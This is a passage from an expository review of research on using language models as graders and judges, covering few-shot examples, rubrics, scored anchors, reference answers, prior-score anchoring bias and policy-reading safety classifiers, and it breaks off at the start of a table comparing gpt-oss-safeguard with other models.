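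In newer work with expert grades, the benefit of adding examples levels off early. In *Quality-Conditioned Agreement in Automated Short Answer Scoring*, Gurin Schleifer, Ariely and colleagues (2026) had models decide whether Israeli pupils' answers contained each of ten points. One question was why smoking makes exercise harder, and the other was why anaemia does. Each point had its own prompt, with two to ten randomly chosen examples. With two examples, GPT-4o disagreed with the expert on an average of 1.9 points per answer about smoking and 2.0 about anaemia. This fell to about 1.5 for both questions with six examples and about 1.4 with ten. A second human expert disagreed with the first on an average of only 0.2 points for smoking and 0.3 for anaemia.

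The additional examples helped mainly with partly correct answers, since two were enough for completely correct ones. For answers that contained five of the ten points, GPT-4o's disagreements on the smoking question fell from 3.5 to 2.4 as the number of examples rose from two to ten. Because the examples were chosen at random, we can't tell from these figures whether a few well-chosen borderline answers would have worked as well and taken less of the expert's time.

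With long essays, extra examples seem to stop helping sooner. The interview study got its best single-prompt result with three examples and did worse with four or five. In the Austrian study, one or four similar essays worked better than seven, though that comparison may be weak evidence. Seven exam essays add many pages for the model to process while it marks the eighth, whereas a short biology answer adds only a line or two to the prompt.

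### Why the results conflict

Criteria should help most when they contain decisions that the model could not have guessed. IELTS publishes its criteria, and there is a lot of advice online about how to meet them, so a model has probably learned them already. It could not have guessed that a particular half-right answer about a virus earns a quarter of a point in Ljubljana. Similarly, a lecturer who writes "cite a source, 2 marks" gives the model new information, which a paragraph on the importance of clear grammar probably would not.

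This doesn't explain everything, because school essay rubrics are familiar material too, and a detailed one still worked better than a generic one. Sadler's distinction between criteria and standards may account for the difference. The IELTS descriptions gave the model more properties to consider, such as how fully the candidate had responded to the task and how well the main ideas were supported, but didn't specify how much of each was needed for a 6. The school essay rubric described what each score looks like. But Kucia and colleagues' long guidelines did too, and they still tended to make results worse when models had to give several scores, so the explanation is at best partial.

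The studies also used different kinds of examples. Zhao and colleagues and Poličar and colleagues used answers to the question the model was marking, so an example could show how many marks to deduct for a particular mistake. Manakina and Bogdanov's sample essays could not do this, because candidates were writing about many different subjects. Adding them still cut the average error from about 1.55 points to 0.85 when the model marked each criterion separately. General examples like these can show a model how severely to mark. Agreement, measured by kappa, also rose from about 0.35 to 0.55, but correcting a model's severity can raise kappa too, so the increase doesn't show whether the model got better at telling better essays from worse ones.

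Difficulty has a large effect because it changes how often a new answer resembles one the expert has already graded. A question with one right answer and two common mistakes needs only a few examples. An open question has so many possible answers that the expert could hardly grade examples of them all, so a written rule that applies to unforeseen answers becomes more useful. A study made up mostly of easy questions will therefore tend to favour examples, whatever model it uses.

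Among the models tested so far, stronger ones don't reliably need less help. The weakest do fail in obvious ways. In the bioinformatics course, a Llama model with 8 billion parameters (a rough measure of size) was right on 75% of the required points, compared with 85% to 90% for the others. Mixtral, given a rubric and three graded essays, gave every Austrian exam a 3, which is the same behaviour as Judge B's. Above that level, it is hard to predict which model will do better. Kucia and colleagues' 70-billion-parameter Llama generally beat the 405-billion version, and GPT-5.2 did no better than the older GPT-4o on the biology answers.

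Some of these results probably reflect how well a prompt suits a model. *Automated MMI Scoring* developed its prompts on Llama models, and Llama 4 Maverick reached an agreement of 0.62 on the interviews, while GPT-5 reached 0.43. Gurin Schleifer and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.5 prompts written for GPT-4o, with ten examples each. On the smoking question, Claude was the best of the models that relied on examples, disagreeing with the expert on 0.9 points per answer. The anaemia question had the same rubric and called for nearly the same explanation, but Claude disagreed with the expert on 3.9 points per answer and came last.

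## Physics essays: anchors that correct the scale but not the ranking

Adding sample essays to an IELTS prompt cut the model's error, but that result didn't show whether the model had got better at separating strong essays from weak ones. Yeadon and colleagues measured error and ranking separately on essays from a physics degree at Durham University. Graded anchors cut the models' error by about three-quarters, but their ranking of the essays stayed close to random.

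The essays covered topics such as interpretations of quantum mechanics and the history of electricity. Each script contained five essays of about 300 words and was marked out of 100. Students wrote some of the scripts and AI models wrote the rest. Five experienced markers assessed all 60 scripts. The researchers set aside five scripts as anchors and tested the models on the other 55.

Five models marked the scripts under three conditions: with no guidance, with the human markers' scheme, and with both the scheme and the anchors. The scheme lists course content and ideas that an essay might include. The anchors came from the 5th, 25th, 50th, 75th and 95th percentiles of the human marks, and each showed its average human mark. The "committee" in the table is the average of the five models.

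| | No guidance | Mark scheme | Scheme and anchors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models' average mark (humans: 66.3) | 52.4 | 53.6 | 64.0 |
| Standard deviation (humans: 6.1) | 11.0 | 9.8 | 4.3 |
| Committee's mean absolute error | 13.42 | 12.86 | 3.16 |
| Committee's rank correlation with humans | 0.088 | −0.044 | 0.034 |

The scheme alone lowered GPT-5.2's error from 11.0 to 8.7 but raised Grok 4.1's from 9.6 to 14.5. With the anchors, every model's error fell to between 3.0 and 5.9. No model's rank correlation was distinguishable from zero in any condition.

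### How the error fell

Without guidance, the models marked about 14 points below the humans on average. The committee's error was 13.42, so harsh marking accounts for nearly all of that error.

The anchors showed the models where human marks lie and how little those marks vary. In the prompt that Yeadon and colleagues published, the five anchors have marks of 12.2, 13.0, 13.4, 13.6 and 14.2 out of 20, equivalent to 61, 65, 67, 68 and 71 out of 100. Even the weakest anchor's mark is above the 10 that a model might otherwise have given an essay. Yeadon and colleagues also instructed the models to use the anchors only for calibrating their marks.

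Three invented scripts show how this can cut the error without improving the order:

| | Script 1 | Script 2 | Script 3 | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human average | 63 | 66 | 70 | |
| Judge without anchors | 55 | 50 | 52 | 14 |
| Judge with anchors | 67 | 65 | 66 | 3 |

The judge moves all its marks into the sixties and closer together, and the error falls by 11. But it still ranks Script 1 first and Script 2 last, while the humans rank Script 3 first and Script 1 last.

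A judge who gave every script 67 without reading any of them would miss the five anchor marks by 6, 2, 0, 1 and 4, an average of 2.6. If the marks for the other scripts vary about as much, that judge's average error would be lower than the committee's 3.16.

The committee's error was also smaller than the average gap between two human markers, which was 6.84. Yeadon and colleagues rightly don't treat this as evidence of better marking. The committee was compared with the average of five people's marks, which varies much less from script to script than one person's marks do.

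### The human markers barely agreed either

The correlation between two human markers' rankings averaged only 0.054. The intraclass correlation was 0.035, meaning that an estimated 3.5% of the variation in one marker's scores reflected differences between scripts that other markers would also see.

Averaging several markers removes some of the noise. By the standard formula, the reliability of a five-marker average is

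5 × 0.035 / (1 + 4 × 0.035) ≈ 0.15

Even a perfect judge could expect a correlation of at most about 0.39 with such an average, which is the square root of this value. The true ceiling could be much higher or lower, since the 95% interval for the 0.035 runs from −0.01 to 0.11.

Marks this unreliable also limit what the anchors could have taught, because the script at the 95th percentile may have been no better than the one at the 5th. A model that studied the difference between them would have learned mostly noise. The experiment therefore leaves open whether anchors can teach a ranking when experts agree on one, though it does show that a large fall in error is no evidence that they have done so.

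The models marked systematically. When DeepSeek-V3.2 marked the scripts six times, its rankings correlated with one another at 0.82 or more, but with the human ranking at only 0.15 without guidance and −0.03 with the scheme. Its ranking may partly reflect whether a person or an AI wrote each essay. The models generally gave AI-written essays lower marks, while the human markers gave AI-written and human-written essays almost identical average marks.

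### Questions and plots

The same models were good at ranking other kinds of physics work. On 771 Durham exam questions, the committee's rank correlation with the human marks was 0.70 without a solution to mark from. On 1,151 school and textbook questions, it was 0.85 without a solution and 0.89 with the official one.

Yeadon and colleagues tested false solutions on the school and textbook questions, with errors such as a flipped sign or a number ten times too large. The committee's average error rose from 13% of the available marks without a solution to 32% with a false one, but its rank correlation only fell to 0.77. The false solutions harmed the accuracy of the marks far more than the ranking, much as the anchors had improved the essay marks without improving the ranking. The answers to these questions all came from older AI models, so results might differ for students' answers.

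Three of the models also marked 1,400 plots from a laboratory course, using a short description of each score from 0 to 5. Their rank correlations with human markers ranged from 0.84 to 0.91. Yeadon and colleagues attribute the contrast with essays to how clearly each task defines a good response. The plots were also easier to rank because their quality varied more. The standard deviation of human totals was about 22 percentage points for the plots and 6 for the essays.

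### Can rescaling do the same job?

If anchors mainly correct a judge's scale, an expert could leave them out and adjust the model's scores afterwards. Rangel and Davalos (2026), in *Close in Order, Off in Scale*, tried this with 18 open-weight models on 1,000 American school essays that human raters had scored from 1 to 6. The models gave 97% of essays a 2, 3 or 4, while the human raters gave those scores to 85%.

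The researchers used 100 human-scored essays to work out where each score should begin on a model's own scale. Moving these boundaries can't reverse the order of two essays. After the adjustment, the best single model's quadratic weighted kappa fell from 0.58 to 0.54. The average of the best three models reached 0.62. A formula based only on essay length reached 0.69, and combining the three models with length reached 0.76, about the level of agreement between human raters.

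Rangel and Davalos conclude that calibration limits these models more than capacity does. Their results only partly support this, because the largest gain came from adding essay length to the formula, which changes the order of the essays as well as the scale. The new order may not be better, since the human scores rose steeply with length and, as the researchers acknowledge, the formula may reproduce a habit of the raters. Newer closed models may need less correction. Claude Fable 5.1 reached 0.75 with no adjustment, though on only 50 essays.

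Examples in the prompt can sometimes help more than rescaling the judge's scores. In *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026), showing the judge human-rated items improved its agreement with people, while adjusting its scores with fewer than about 40 such items gave no dependable gain.

### A score left over from an earlier round

Sometimes a judge sees an earlier mark for the item it is scoring, for example when software sends back a revised draft with its old score attached. Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, tested how such scores affect the judge.

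Eight models scored 20 texts from 0 to 5, with 4 as the threshold for acceptance. One prompt contained only the task, the text and a rubric. A second also described the text as a revision. A third added an attempt number and a "prior score", which the researchers drew at random from between 0 and 3.99. The texts were the same in all three conditions, and the prior score was unrelated to their quality.

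The prompt with a prior score lowered the average for all eight models compared with the plain prompt, and clearly for seven. The drop was 0.01 points for Llama 3.1 8B, 0.41 for GPT-4.1 and 0.71 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose acceptance rate fell by 22 percentage points. The experiment can't show whether high prior scores would raise marks, because it used none. It also can't separate the effect of the score from that of the attempt number.

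The size of the prior score didn't always affect GPT-4.1's marks. On one piece of creative writing, a prior score lowered its average mark from 5.00 to 4.36, and it made little difference whether that score was 1.0 or 3.9. Kapetanovic and colleagues suggest a threshold effect, in which the presence of a prior score lowers the mark by a step. But on a summarisation task, each extra point in the prior score raised GPT-4.1's mark by about 0.27, so a threshold effect doesn't explain every case.

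They tried two remedies on that summarisation task, where the prior score lowered the mark by 0.43 with the normal prompt. The drop grew to 0.63 when the prompt also required GPT-4.1 to analyse each criterion before scoring. With a warning to disregard earlier scores, the drop was 0.46, although marks no longer rose with the prior score.

The warning worked better on real data from a system that sorts messaging campaigns into three compliance classes. Showing GPT-4.1 a wrong earlier label cut its accuracy from 76% to 68% on 219 cases. With the warning, accuracy was 74% whether or not the prompt included the label. On 222 cases that an earlier classifier had got wrong, GPT-4.1 corrected 22% when the prompt left out the old label and 11% when it included it. Leaving earlier verdicts out of the prompt is safer than relying on a warning.

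### One scored reference example

In *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques*, Lail and Markham (2026) tested the smallest possible set of anchors on RewardBench 2, where each question has one good answer and three worse ones. The judge, GPT-5.4, scored each answer from 1 to 10 and succeeded only if the good answer scored higher than all three others. It saw either no reference example or one of four kinds of reference example, taken from other questions.

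| Reference example | One score per answer | Average of eight scores |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71.7% | 81.5% |
| High (a good answer) | 72.4% | 81.0% |
| Low (a bad answer) | 73.8% | 81.7% |
| Both | 72.8% | 81.5% |
| From another category of question | 72.4% | 81.7% |

The figures are uncertain by about two points either way, so even the low example's gain of 2.1 points is weak evidence. The gains disappeared when the judge scored every answer eight times, which cost 5.0 times as much as scoring once, or 5.6 times as much with the low example added. A one-sentence criterion was better value. The one for mathematics was to check whether the reasoning was valid and the final answer accurate. Such criteria raised success to 74.7% with one score per answer, at 1.1 times the basic cost, and to 83.6% with eight, at 5.3 times.

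Examples had little chance to help in this test. The scores on the reference examples came from the same model, not from an expert. The judge also saw the same example with all four answers, so becoming harsher or more lenient overall would not change the winner. Because the test counted only winners, it couldn't detect a better scale, whereas the error measure in the physics study captured almost only that kind of improvement.

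An example from another category did as well as a good answer from the same category, so any small benefit from the examples probably didn't come from showing what makes a good answer in mathematics or safety.

### The order and mix of examples

Researchers noticed early that a model's answers depend on how its examples are arranged. In *Calibrate Before Use* (2021), Tony Zhao and colleagues found that GPT-3 favoured the label that appeared most often among its examples. According to *Order Matters* (2025), the same work showed that reordering the examples could change accuracy by tens of percentage points, and Lu and colleagues found in 2022 that a bad order could lower accuracy almost to chance.

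The last example affected marks for the Austrian essays too, but the size of this effect varies a lot between models. Yoshida (2024), in *The Impact of Example Selection in Few-Shot Prompting on Automated Essay Scoring*, gave six versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 the same 72 essays with 117 different sets of one to three examples. The regression results for sets of three imply that ending on a high-scoring example instead of a low-scoring one raised GPT-3.5's scores by about 0.3 or 0.4 points on a five-point scale. For GPT-4 the difference was at most about 0.06. The number of high or low examples had smaller and less consistent effects.

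The mix of verdicts can matter much more when a judge only accepts or rejects. *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (Ahmad, Ahmed and Citi, 2026) gave a small Llama model a prompt containing four examples with verdicts and had it decide whether AI-written answers to questions about videos matched reference answers. The table shows how often the judge accepted the same 200 answers from each of two collections.

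| Verdicts in the examples | First collection (people: 56.5%) | Second collection (people: 63.5%) |
|---|---|---|
| One yes, three no | 58.0% | 64.0% |
| Two yes, two no (two sets) | 55.5%, 55.0% | 61.5%, 66.0% |
| Three yes, one no | 86.0% | 83.0% |

With mostly positive examples, the judge made 73 errors on the first collection, 66 of them wrong acceptances. Ahmad and colleagues conclude that an unbalanced mix can inflate acceptance but not reduce it. They suggest that the model already tends to accept, so positive examples strengthen that tendency, while negative ones first have to overcome it.

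That conclusion rests on one set of examples for each kind of imbalance, and the mostly positive set also had a different mix of question types. Acceptance also depended on which examples the researchers drew, ranging from 53% to 71% on the first collection's full test set when the prompt contained only one. But the other four-example sets gave results within about four points of one another, so the mostly positive set did have an unusual effect. Experts who like to illustrate a standard with good work could easily produce a similar set.

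Balancing the verdicts brought the judge's acceptance rate into line with people's, but didn't make its individual decisions reliable. Across the experiment, the judge's kappa with people was between 0.17 and 0.36, while the kappa between two people was 0.69.

Replacing the examples with a rubric doesn't remove order effects. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) found that the order of a rubric's score levels and the order of its criteria also biased six model judges.

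### Telling useful calibration from harmful anchoring

Correcting the scale is worthwhile in itself when a mark decides whether someone passes. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) argues that a judge's severity then matters more for fairness than whether it ranks work correctly. Anchors that make a harsh judge match the expert's pass mark are therefore useful, provided the judge could already rank the work. If it couldn't, the right number of people may pass without being the ones who should.

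An expert should therefore check the judge's ranking as well as the error, using items that aren't among the examples. Before that, two or more experts should mark some of the same items independently. If their rankings hardly agree, as at Durham, the experts need to settle the standard before anyone can tell whether a judge has learned it.

Comparing the anchored judge with simple baselines shows how much of its improvement comes from judgement. One baseline gives every item the expert's average mark, and another adds a constant to the marks the judge gave without anchors. Rangel and Davalos also recommend reporting how well essay length alone predicts the human scores. If the anchored judge can't beat these baselines, the anchors have probably conveyed little more than the usual range of marks.

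A more direct check is to put wrong scores on the examples. If the examples convey the expert's standard, agreement with the expert should be clearly better with true scores than with false ones. *Do Clinician-Scored Examples Help LLMs Code ADOS-2 from Hour-Long Transcripts?* (2026) tested this with a model that scored autism assessments from transcripts. Corrupting the example scores changed about a third of the model's predictions, often towards the corrupted scores, so the model was reacting to them. But correct scores gave no better agreement with clinicians than corrupted scores or no examples, so it had not learned the clinicians' standard.

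The expert should also try several sets of examples in different orders. Ahmad and colleagues recommend at least four sets with a balanced mix of verdicts, plus a comparison without examples. If the same answer earns a 4 with one set and a 6 with another, its mark depends too much on the choice of examples.

These checks need repeating for each judge and each criterion. In a small test in *Who judges the judges?* (2026), five graded examples per criterion raised overall agreement for three of four models by 5 to 12 percentage points. The fourth model's overall agreement hardly changed because a 44-point gain on one criterion offset losses on others, including a 30-point loss on one.

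## Reference answers in computer science exams and long-form writing

A reference answer usually comes without a mark, so unlike the physics anchors it can't show a judge where an expert's scores lie. What it can do is supply knowledge that the judge lacks. An assistant who doesn't know that volcanic ash falls out of the air within weeks could easily give the ash explanation full marks, and the geography lecturer's model answer, with its sulphate droplets, guards against that. A reference also turns assessment into comparison. The assistant no longer has to decide in the abstract whether an explanation is "adequate", only which parts of the model answer the student's answer contains. (A student's full-mark answer can do the same job, as in Zhao and colleagues' marking system.)

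The knowledge in a reference answer should matter less as judges improve. On the textbook physics questions, the official solution improved the committee's ranking only slightly, presumably because the models could already solve most of the problems. Comparing answers with the reference might still help a judge who knows the subject, because a question can have several defensible answers and the reference shows which one the expert had in mind.

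### Marking code with and without the solution

Habibullah, Alshoibi and colleagues (2026), in *Where LLM Graders Succeed and Break*, tested how a reference solution affects the way models mark code. Their first exam, in computer vision, had 570 students. Two human graders independently marked each submission out of 35, and the average of their totals served as the correct mark. The two graders differed by 2.61 points on average.

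The full prompt contained the question, a rubric, a reference solution, grading guidelines, a breakdown of the items that could earn marks, and the student's work. The researchers removed one component at a time. The models couldn't run the code, and the researchers had stripped out any output, so the models had to tell whether a program worked just by reading it.

The table gives the mean absolute error for two Google models, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets, followed by how far each model marked too high or too low on average.

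| Prompt | Gemini Flash-Lite, 570 students | Gemini 3 Flash, first 100 students |
|---|---|---|
| Full | 3.34 (3.15 to 3.53), 1.8 too low | 1.23 (1.02 to 1.49), 0.2 too low |
| No reference solution | 4.13 (3.83 to 4.42), 3.3 too high | 1.63 (1.32 to 2.02), 0.7 too high |
| No guidelines | 3.34 (3.16 to 3.52), 1.4 too low | 1.60 (1.30 to 1.93), 0.8 too high |
| No breakdown | 3.22 (3.03 to 3.43), 1.5 too low | 1.25 (1.01 to 1.51), 0.1 too low |

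Flash-Lite, the weaker model, did worse without the reference, and the two intervals don't overlap. Removing the breakdown made no detectable difference. The rubric stayed in the prompt throughout, so this result doesn't show that Flash-Lite could have managed without written criteria.

The results for Gemini 3 Flash are inconclusive because all its intervals overlap. Overlap doesn't rule out a real difference, especially when a model marks the same students each time, but settling the question would take a student-by-student comparison, which the paper doesn't report for these prompts. In the reported figures, removing the guidelines worsened this model's marking about as much as removing the reference did.

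Flash-Lite also graded less accurately without the reference on a second exam, which was worth about 65 points and taken by 1,038 students in a machine learning course. Its error rose from 7.53 (7.20 to 7.87) to 12.46 (12.03 to 12.89). The error of Gemini 3 Flash, again measured on only 100 students, rose from 3.87 to 4.35, which could easily be due to chance. On both exams, the weaker model's error increased more, as expected if a reference partly makes up for missing knowledge.

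Flash-Lite also improved greatly when the researchers let it reason before marking, from 3.34 to 2.05 on the first exam. Perhaps a model that reasons can work out the solution itself and doesn't need to see one. Habibullah and colleagues always left the reference in the prompt when they turned reasoning on, so their results can't confirm this.

### A reference makes the marking stricter

Three open-weights models (models that anyone can download) complicate the case for references. On the first exam, all three marked more accurately without one.

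| Model | First exam: error with / without reference | First exam: average bias | Second exam: error with / without reference | Second exam: average bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Flash-Lite | 3.34 / 4.13 | −1.8 / +3.3 | 7.53 / 12.46 | +6.0 / +12.2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.23 / 1.63 | −0.2 / +0.7 | 3.87 / 4.35 | +3.0 / +3.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 5.68 / 4.29 | −4.8 / +2.2 | 6.88 / 7.51 | +3.8 / +5.6 |
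| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 4.50 / 3.60 | −2.7 / +1.3 | 11.12 / 11.96 | +10.4 / +11.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 7.49 / 3.12 | −7.4 / −1.6 | 4.57 / 4.73 | −0.2 / +1.2 |

The errors go in both directions, but removing the reference raised the average mark in all ten comparisons. A model solution helps a judge see what a student has left out, and without one the judge tends to give the benefit of the doubt. Whether the stricter marking helps depends on how harsh or generous the judge already was. On the first exam, the three Qwen models were too harsh with the reference, so removing it brought their marks closer to the human graders'. On the second exam, most of the models were already too generous.

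Qwen2.5-Coder-32B was the extreme case, marking the first exam more than seven points too low when the reference was in the prompt. Its explanations often penalised valid differences from the reference, such as different variable names or a different order of neural network layers. It had started to mark answers on their resemblance to the reference, which would also hurt the geography student who wrote about the eruption of 1809. This evidence is informal because Habibullah and colleagues don't report how often it happened. On the second exam, the same model with a reference was almost unbiased.

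In these exams, then, much of the reference's effect was on how severely the models graded, which is where Judge A errs. The paper gives rank correlations only for prompts that included the reference, so we can't tell from it whether references helped the models separate better work from worse.

### What half a solution is worth

The rubric, not the reference, has to settle what an unfinished solution deserves, and a careless instruction can undo its work.

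Habibullah and colleagues added a short preamble of the kind an instructor might write. It told the model to be a harsh teaching assistant, to award the minimum defensible score, and to "never give partial credit if the task does not run correctly". The model still had the reference and the rubric. On the first exam, 14 of 17 open-weights models had an error of at least 8 points out of 35, and three of them effectively stopped grading, giving zero to all or nearly all the students. The sentence about partial credit alone had this effect on two of the three, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral Small 24B. Models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic became harsher but kept grading. GPT-5.5's error, for example, rose from 2.43 to 4.43.

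In one case, both human graders gave a student 12 out of 12 for a question. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B wrote that the student had completed most of the tasks correctly, itemised credits totalling 10 points, and then entered a score of 0. The model had evidently compared the work with the solution well enough, but it lacked a sensible way to turn the comparison into a mark.

Graded examples can supply some of what a reference answer and a rubric leave out. The researchers added two worked examples per question, with scores and explanations from one of their best Gemini models. Qwen3-Coder-30B's error fell from 4.50 to 3.34 on the first exam and from 11.12 to 5.84 on the second, where it over-marked by 4.6 points instead of 10.4. Flash-Lite improved by only 0.3 points on the first exam. The prompt already held a reference and a rubric, so the examples must have added something new, although much of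 it again seems to have been how strictly to mark.

Researchers also trained five small open models on the human graders' marks for about 3,900 answers across both exams. On first-exam students held out of the training, the models' errors fell from between 4.06 and 7.99 to between 1.75 and 2.01. After training, the harsh preamble hardly affected them. Few lecturers have that many graded answers, but those who do can gain more by training a model on them than by rewording the prompt.

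### A professional text as the yardstick

Feng, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *RAVEL* that, for writing, a reference mattered more than anything else they gave the judge. One might have expected it to help less with writing than with code, because two good essays on the same subject may have little in common.

The reference answers were existing professional texts, including fiction, essays, speeches and contracts. For each text, an instruction was written that could have produced it. Models had to fill a gap in a text, expand an outline, revise a draft in response to a critique, or write a whole text from a brief instruction. GPT-5.2 was the judge.

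To check the judge, 36 people with writing backgrounds scored nine model-written texts for each of 200 instructions. The researchers paired texts and counted how often the judge preferred the one people had scored higher. They repeated this without the descriptions of each score level (the "rubric"), without the list of qualities to assess (the "traits", such as logical flow), and without the reference.

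| Judge's prompt | Fill a gap | Expand an outline | Revise a draft | Write a whole text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 88% | 88% | 90% | 92% |
| No rubric | 76% | 78% | 74% | 72% |
| No traits | 78% | 82% | 78% | 76% |
| No reference | 72% | 64% | 64% | 56% |

For whole texts, the judge fell from 92% to 56% without a reference, little better than a coin toss. How much of that drop is due to the reference depends on whether the researchers removed the components separately or one after another, which the paper doesn't specify. Separate removal is much more likely. Feng and colleagues attribute all 36 points to the reference, but it would account for only 20 if they had already removed the rubric and the traits. Cumulative removal would also mean that the judge improved in all four tasks when it lost the traits as well as the rubric.

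Every percentage in the table is even, which suggests that each is based on only 50 pairs. A 36-point drop is far too large to be chance in a sample that small. The 16-point gap in the same column between losing the rubric and losing the reference is less certain, since it amounts to about eight pairs. But the reference helped more than the rubric in all four tasks, by an average of 11 points.

The loss was smallest for filling a gap and largest for writing a whole text. A judge can infer much of what belongs in a gap from the surrounding text, and an outline or a critique also narrows the possibilities. With only a brief instruction to write an essay, the judge has to rely on its own idea of how good a professional essay is. On this reading, the reference is closer to an anchor, a sample of the expected quality, than to a list of correct content.

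The judge's prompts support that reading. They set the reference at 6 points out of 10 and have the judge score other texts above or below it, so the experiment tests an anchored reference. Without the reference, the prompt may still have mentioned the 6-point baseline with no text to define it, and some of the lost agreement could come from that confusion. The prompt printed in the paper for whole texts mentions a baseline of 6 but has no slot for a reference, so it isn't clear what the judge was comparing in the task with the biggest effect.

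The human raters also had the reference, at least for the gap-filling task, where their instructions fixed its score at 4 out of 5. The judge and the raters were then comparing texts against the same reference, so removing it from only one of them was bound to reduce agreement. An expert who wants a judge to apply a particular standard wants this shared reference, but the experiment doesn't show that texts closer to it were better by any other standard. A judge that became harsher on every text would still prefer the same one in each pair, so the experiment does measure how the judge orders texts, which the exam results couldn't.

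### When the reference is wrong

A judge that relies on a reference can copy its mistakes, as the models did when they marked physics answers using false solutions. Experts' materials can contain mistakes too. In the machine learning exam, the marking scheme's headline totals contradicted its task tables for all three questions, and the instructors emailed two corrections during grading. Human graders can apply corrections sent by email, but a model will keep using the uncorrected scheme until someone edits its prompt.

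Having a model write the reference saves the expert time but adds a risk. If the same model, or one with similar training, is also the judge, it is less likely to notice errors it would have made itself. For writing tasks, the worry is more about taste. Feng and colleagues compared their professional texts with versions by three models in blind tests, and replaced the human text in the 10.5% of cases where a model's was better. This may well have improved those references, but the paper doesn't report agreement separately for human and model references, so the experiment can't show whether a judge does better with one kind than the other.

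### Marking the parts that matter

An expert can limit some of these problems by showing the judge which parts of the reference count. Chlapanis, Galanis and colleagues (2025), in *GREEKBARBENCH*, tried this on questions from the Greek bar exams, where candidates must apply the law to a set of facts. In one question, a dermatologist's assistant burns a patient's face with pure acid from a mislabelled bottle, and the candidate must say who is liable. In the reference answer, the assistant is liable for negligence under one article of the Civil Code, and the dermatologist is liable as employer under another.

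The official examiners have no explicit guidelines and use their own discretion when comparing each answer with the reference. Chlapanis and colleagues split the mark into three scores from 1 to 10, for the facts, the cited articles and the analysis. Legal experts then highlighted the passages of each reference answer relevant to each score, in three colours, and marked the crucial words within them. The judge had to check whether a candidate's answer covered the highlighted passages and lower the score if crucial words had no counterpart. The experts did not assign points to the passages, which kept their workload small.

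The annotated reference therefore falls between a model answer and a rubric. The geography lecturer could do the same by underlining "sulphate droplets" and "a year or more". The assistant would then know that a student may leave out the word "stratosphere" but not the reason the cold lasted.

To test the highlighting, two Greek lawyers scored answers by five language models to 87 questions. Seven other models or versions then judged the answers, once with the plain reference and once with the annotated one. The researchers used a measure called soft pairwise accuracy, which compares how confidently the lawyers and the judge rank each pair of answering models:

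accuracy = average over all pairs of (1 − |pₕ − pⱼ|)

Here pₕ is calculated from the lawyers' scores and pⱼ from the judge's. Each is the probability of seeing a lead at least as large as the observed one if the two models were equally good. If pₕ is 0.02, a clear win, and pⱼ is 0.30, a doubtful one, the judge gets 0.72 for that pair, although it picked the right winner.

| Judge | Plain reference | Annotated reference |
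|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.723 | 0.856 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.807 | 0.855 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.751 | 0.794 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 0.695 | 0.708 |
| Llama-Krikri-8B | 0.747 | 0.751 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.819 | 0.749 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 0.542 | 0.372 |

With the annotations, five judges improved, two got worse, and GPT-4.1-mini matched the larger and more expensive GPT-4.1. The smallest OpenAI model did much worse, perhaps because it could not handle the extra instruction to follow the highlighting.

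Five answering models make only ten pairs, and a judge that confidently reverses a single pair loses almost 0.1. The best gain in the table, 0.133, is therefore little more than the effect of correcting one reversed pair. The measure also covers only how a judge ranks whole models over 87 questions, so a judge could score well and still misjudge many individual answers. A lecturer who has to mark each student fairly would want to see agreement on individual answers.

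Highlighting parts of the reference answer helps most when a student words things differently, because the judge knows which differences to ignore. A candidate who reaches a sound conclusion through an article that the reference never mentions could still lose marks. Highlighting also makes an error in the highlighted passage more dangerous, because the judge is told to look for it. For partial credit, the judge learns which omissions should lose marks, but not how many marks to deduct.

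## Safety models given a policy or trained on labelled data

Habibullah and colleagues trained small models on about 3,900 graded answers. The training made the models' marking far more accurate, but it also fixed their standard. If the lecturers later decided to be kinder to unfinished programs, the models would keep marking the old way until someone re-marked enough answers to retrain them. Social media platforms and AI companies often have this problem, because they use models to screen more content than people could read and they keep revising their rules.

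### What it costs to change the policy

The traditional way to build a screening model is to train a classifier on thousands of items that people have labelled safe or unsafe. As OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains, such a classifier "never actually sees the safety policy". It has to infer the policy from what the unsafe items have in common. The newer way is to give a reasoning model each item along with the written policy, which consists mainly of criteria, and have the model work out whether the item breaks the rules.

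Suppose a gaming forum bans posts about cheating, then decides to allow posts about cheats in single-player games. If its safety model reads a written policy, the forum adds a sentence to the policy and the new rule applies to the next post. If the model is a classifier trained on labelled posts, moderators have to relabel the existing posts about single-player cheats, probably collect more posts near the new boundary, and retrain the model.

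Those labels take time. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025) report in *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* that policy staff at Meta label a few hundred examples and then spend a couple of months training expert reviewers, who produce a few hundred labels a week. Each round of corrections adds several more weeks. Going from a few hundred good labels to a few thousand usually takes several months and costs at least ten times as much.

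A policy reader is easy to update, but it uses a lot of computing because it has to read the policy, which can be long, and reason about it for every item. Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026), in *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, counted 3,014 words in the policy of the social network Bluesky and 26,298 in Meta's. In some of OpenAI's product launches, reasoning about safety took up as much as 16% of all the computing. OpenAI reduces the computing needed by having small, fast classifiers pick out content that might concern topics such as biology or self-harm, so that the policy reader reviews only that content.

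### OpenAI's policy reader

In October 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, a downloadable model in two sizes that judges content against a policy it is given. It is based on the approach behind an internal tool called Safety Reasoner, which OpenAI trained by rewarding it when its verdicts under a policy matched those of human experts. OpenAI therefore also used expert labels to train Safety Reasoner, but to apply policies in general rather than one particular policy.

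OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) compares six models. In the main test, each model received several policies at once, and an item counted as correct only if the model classified it correctly under every policy. The other two tests used F1, a score that combines precision (the share of flagged items that break the policy) with recall (the share of violations that the model catches).

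| Model | Right under every policy | F1, OpenAI's 2022 moderation set | F1, ToxicChat |
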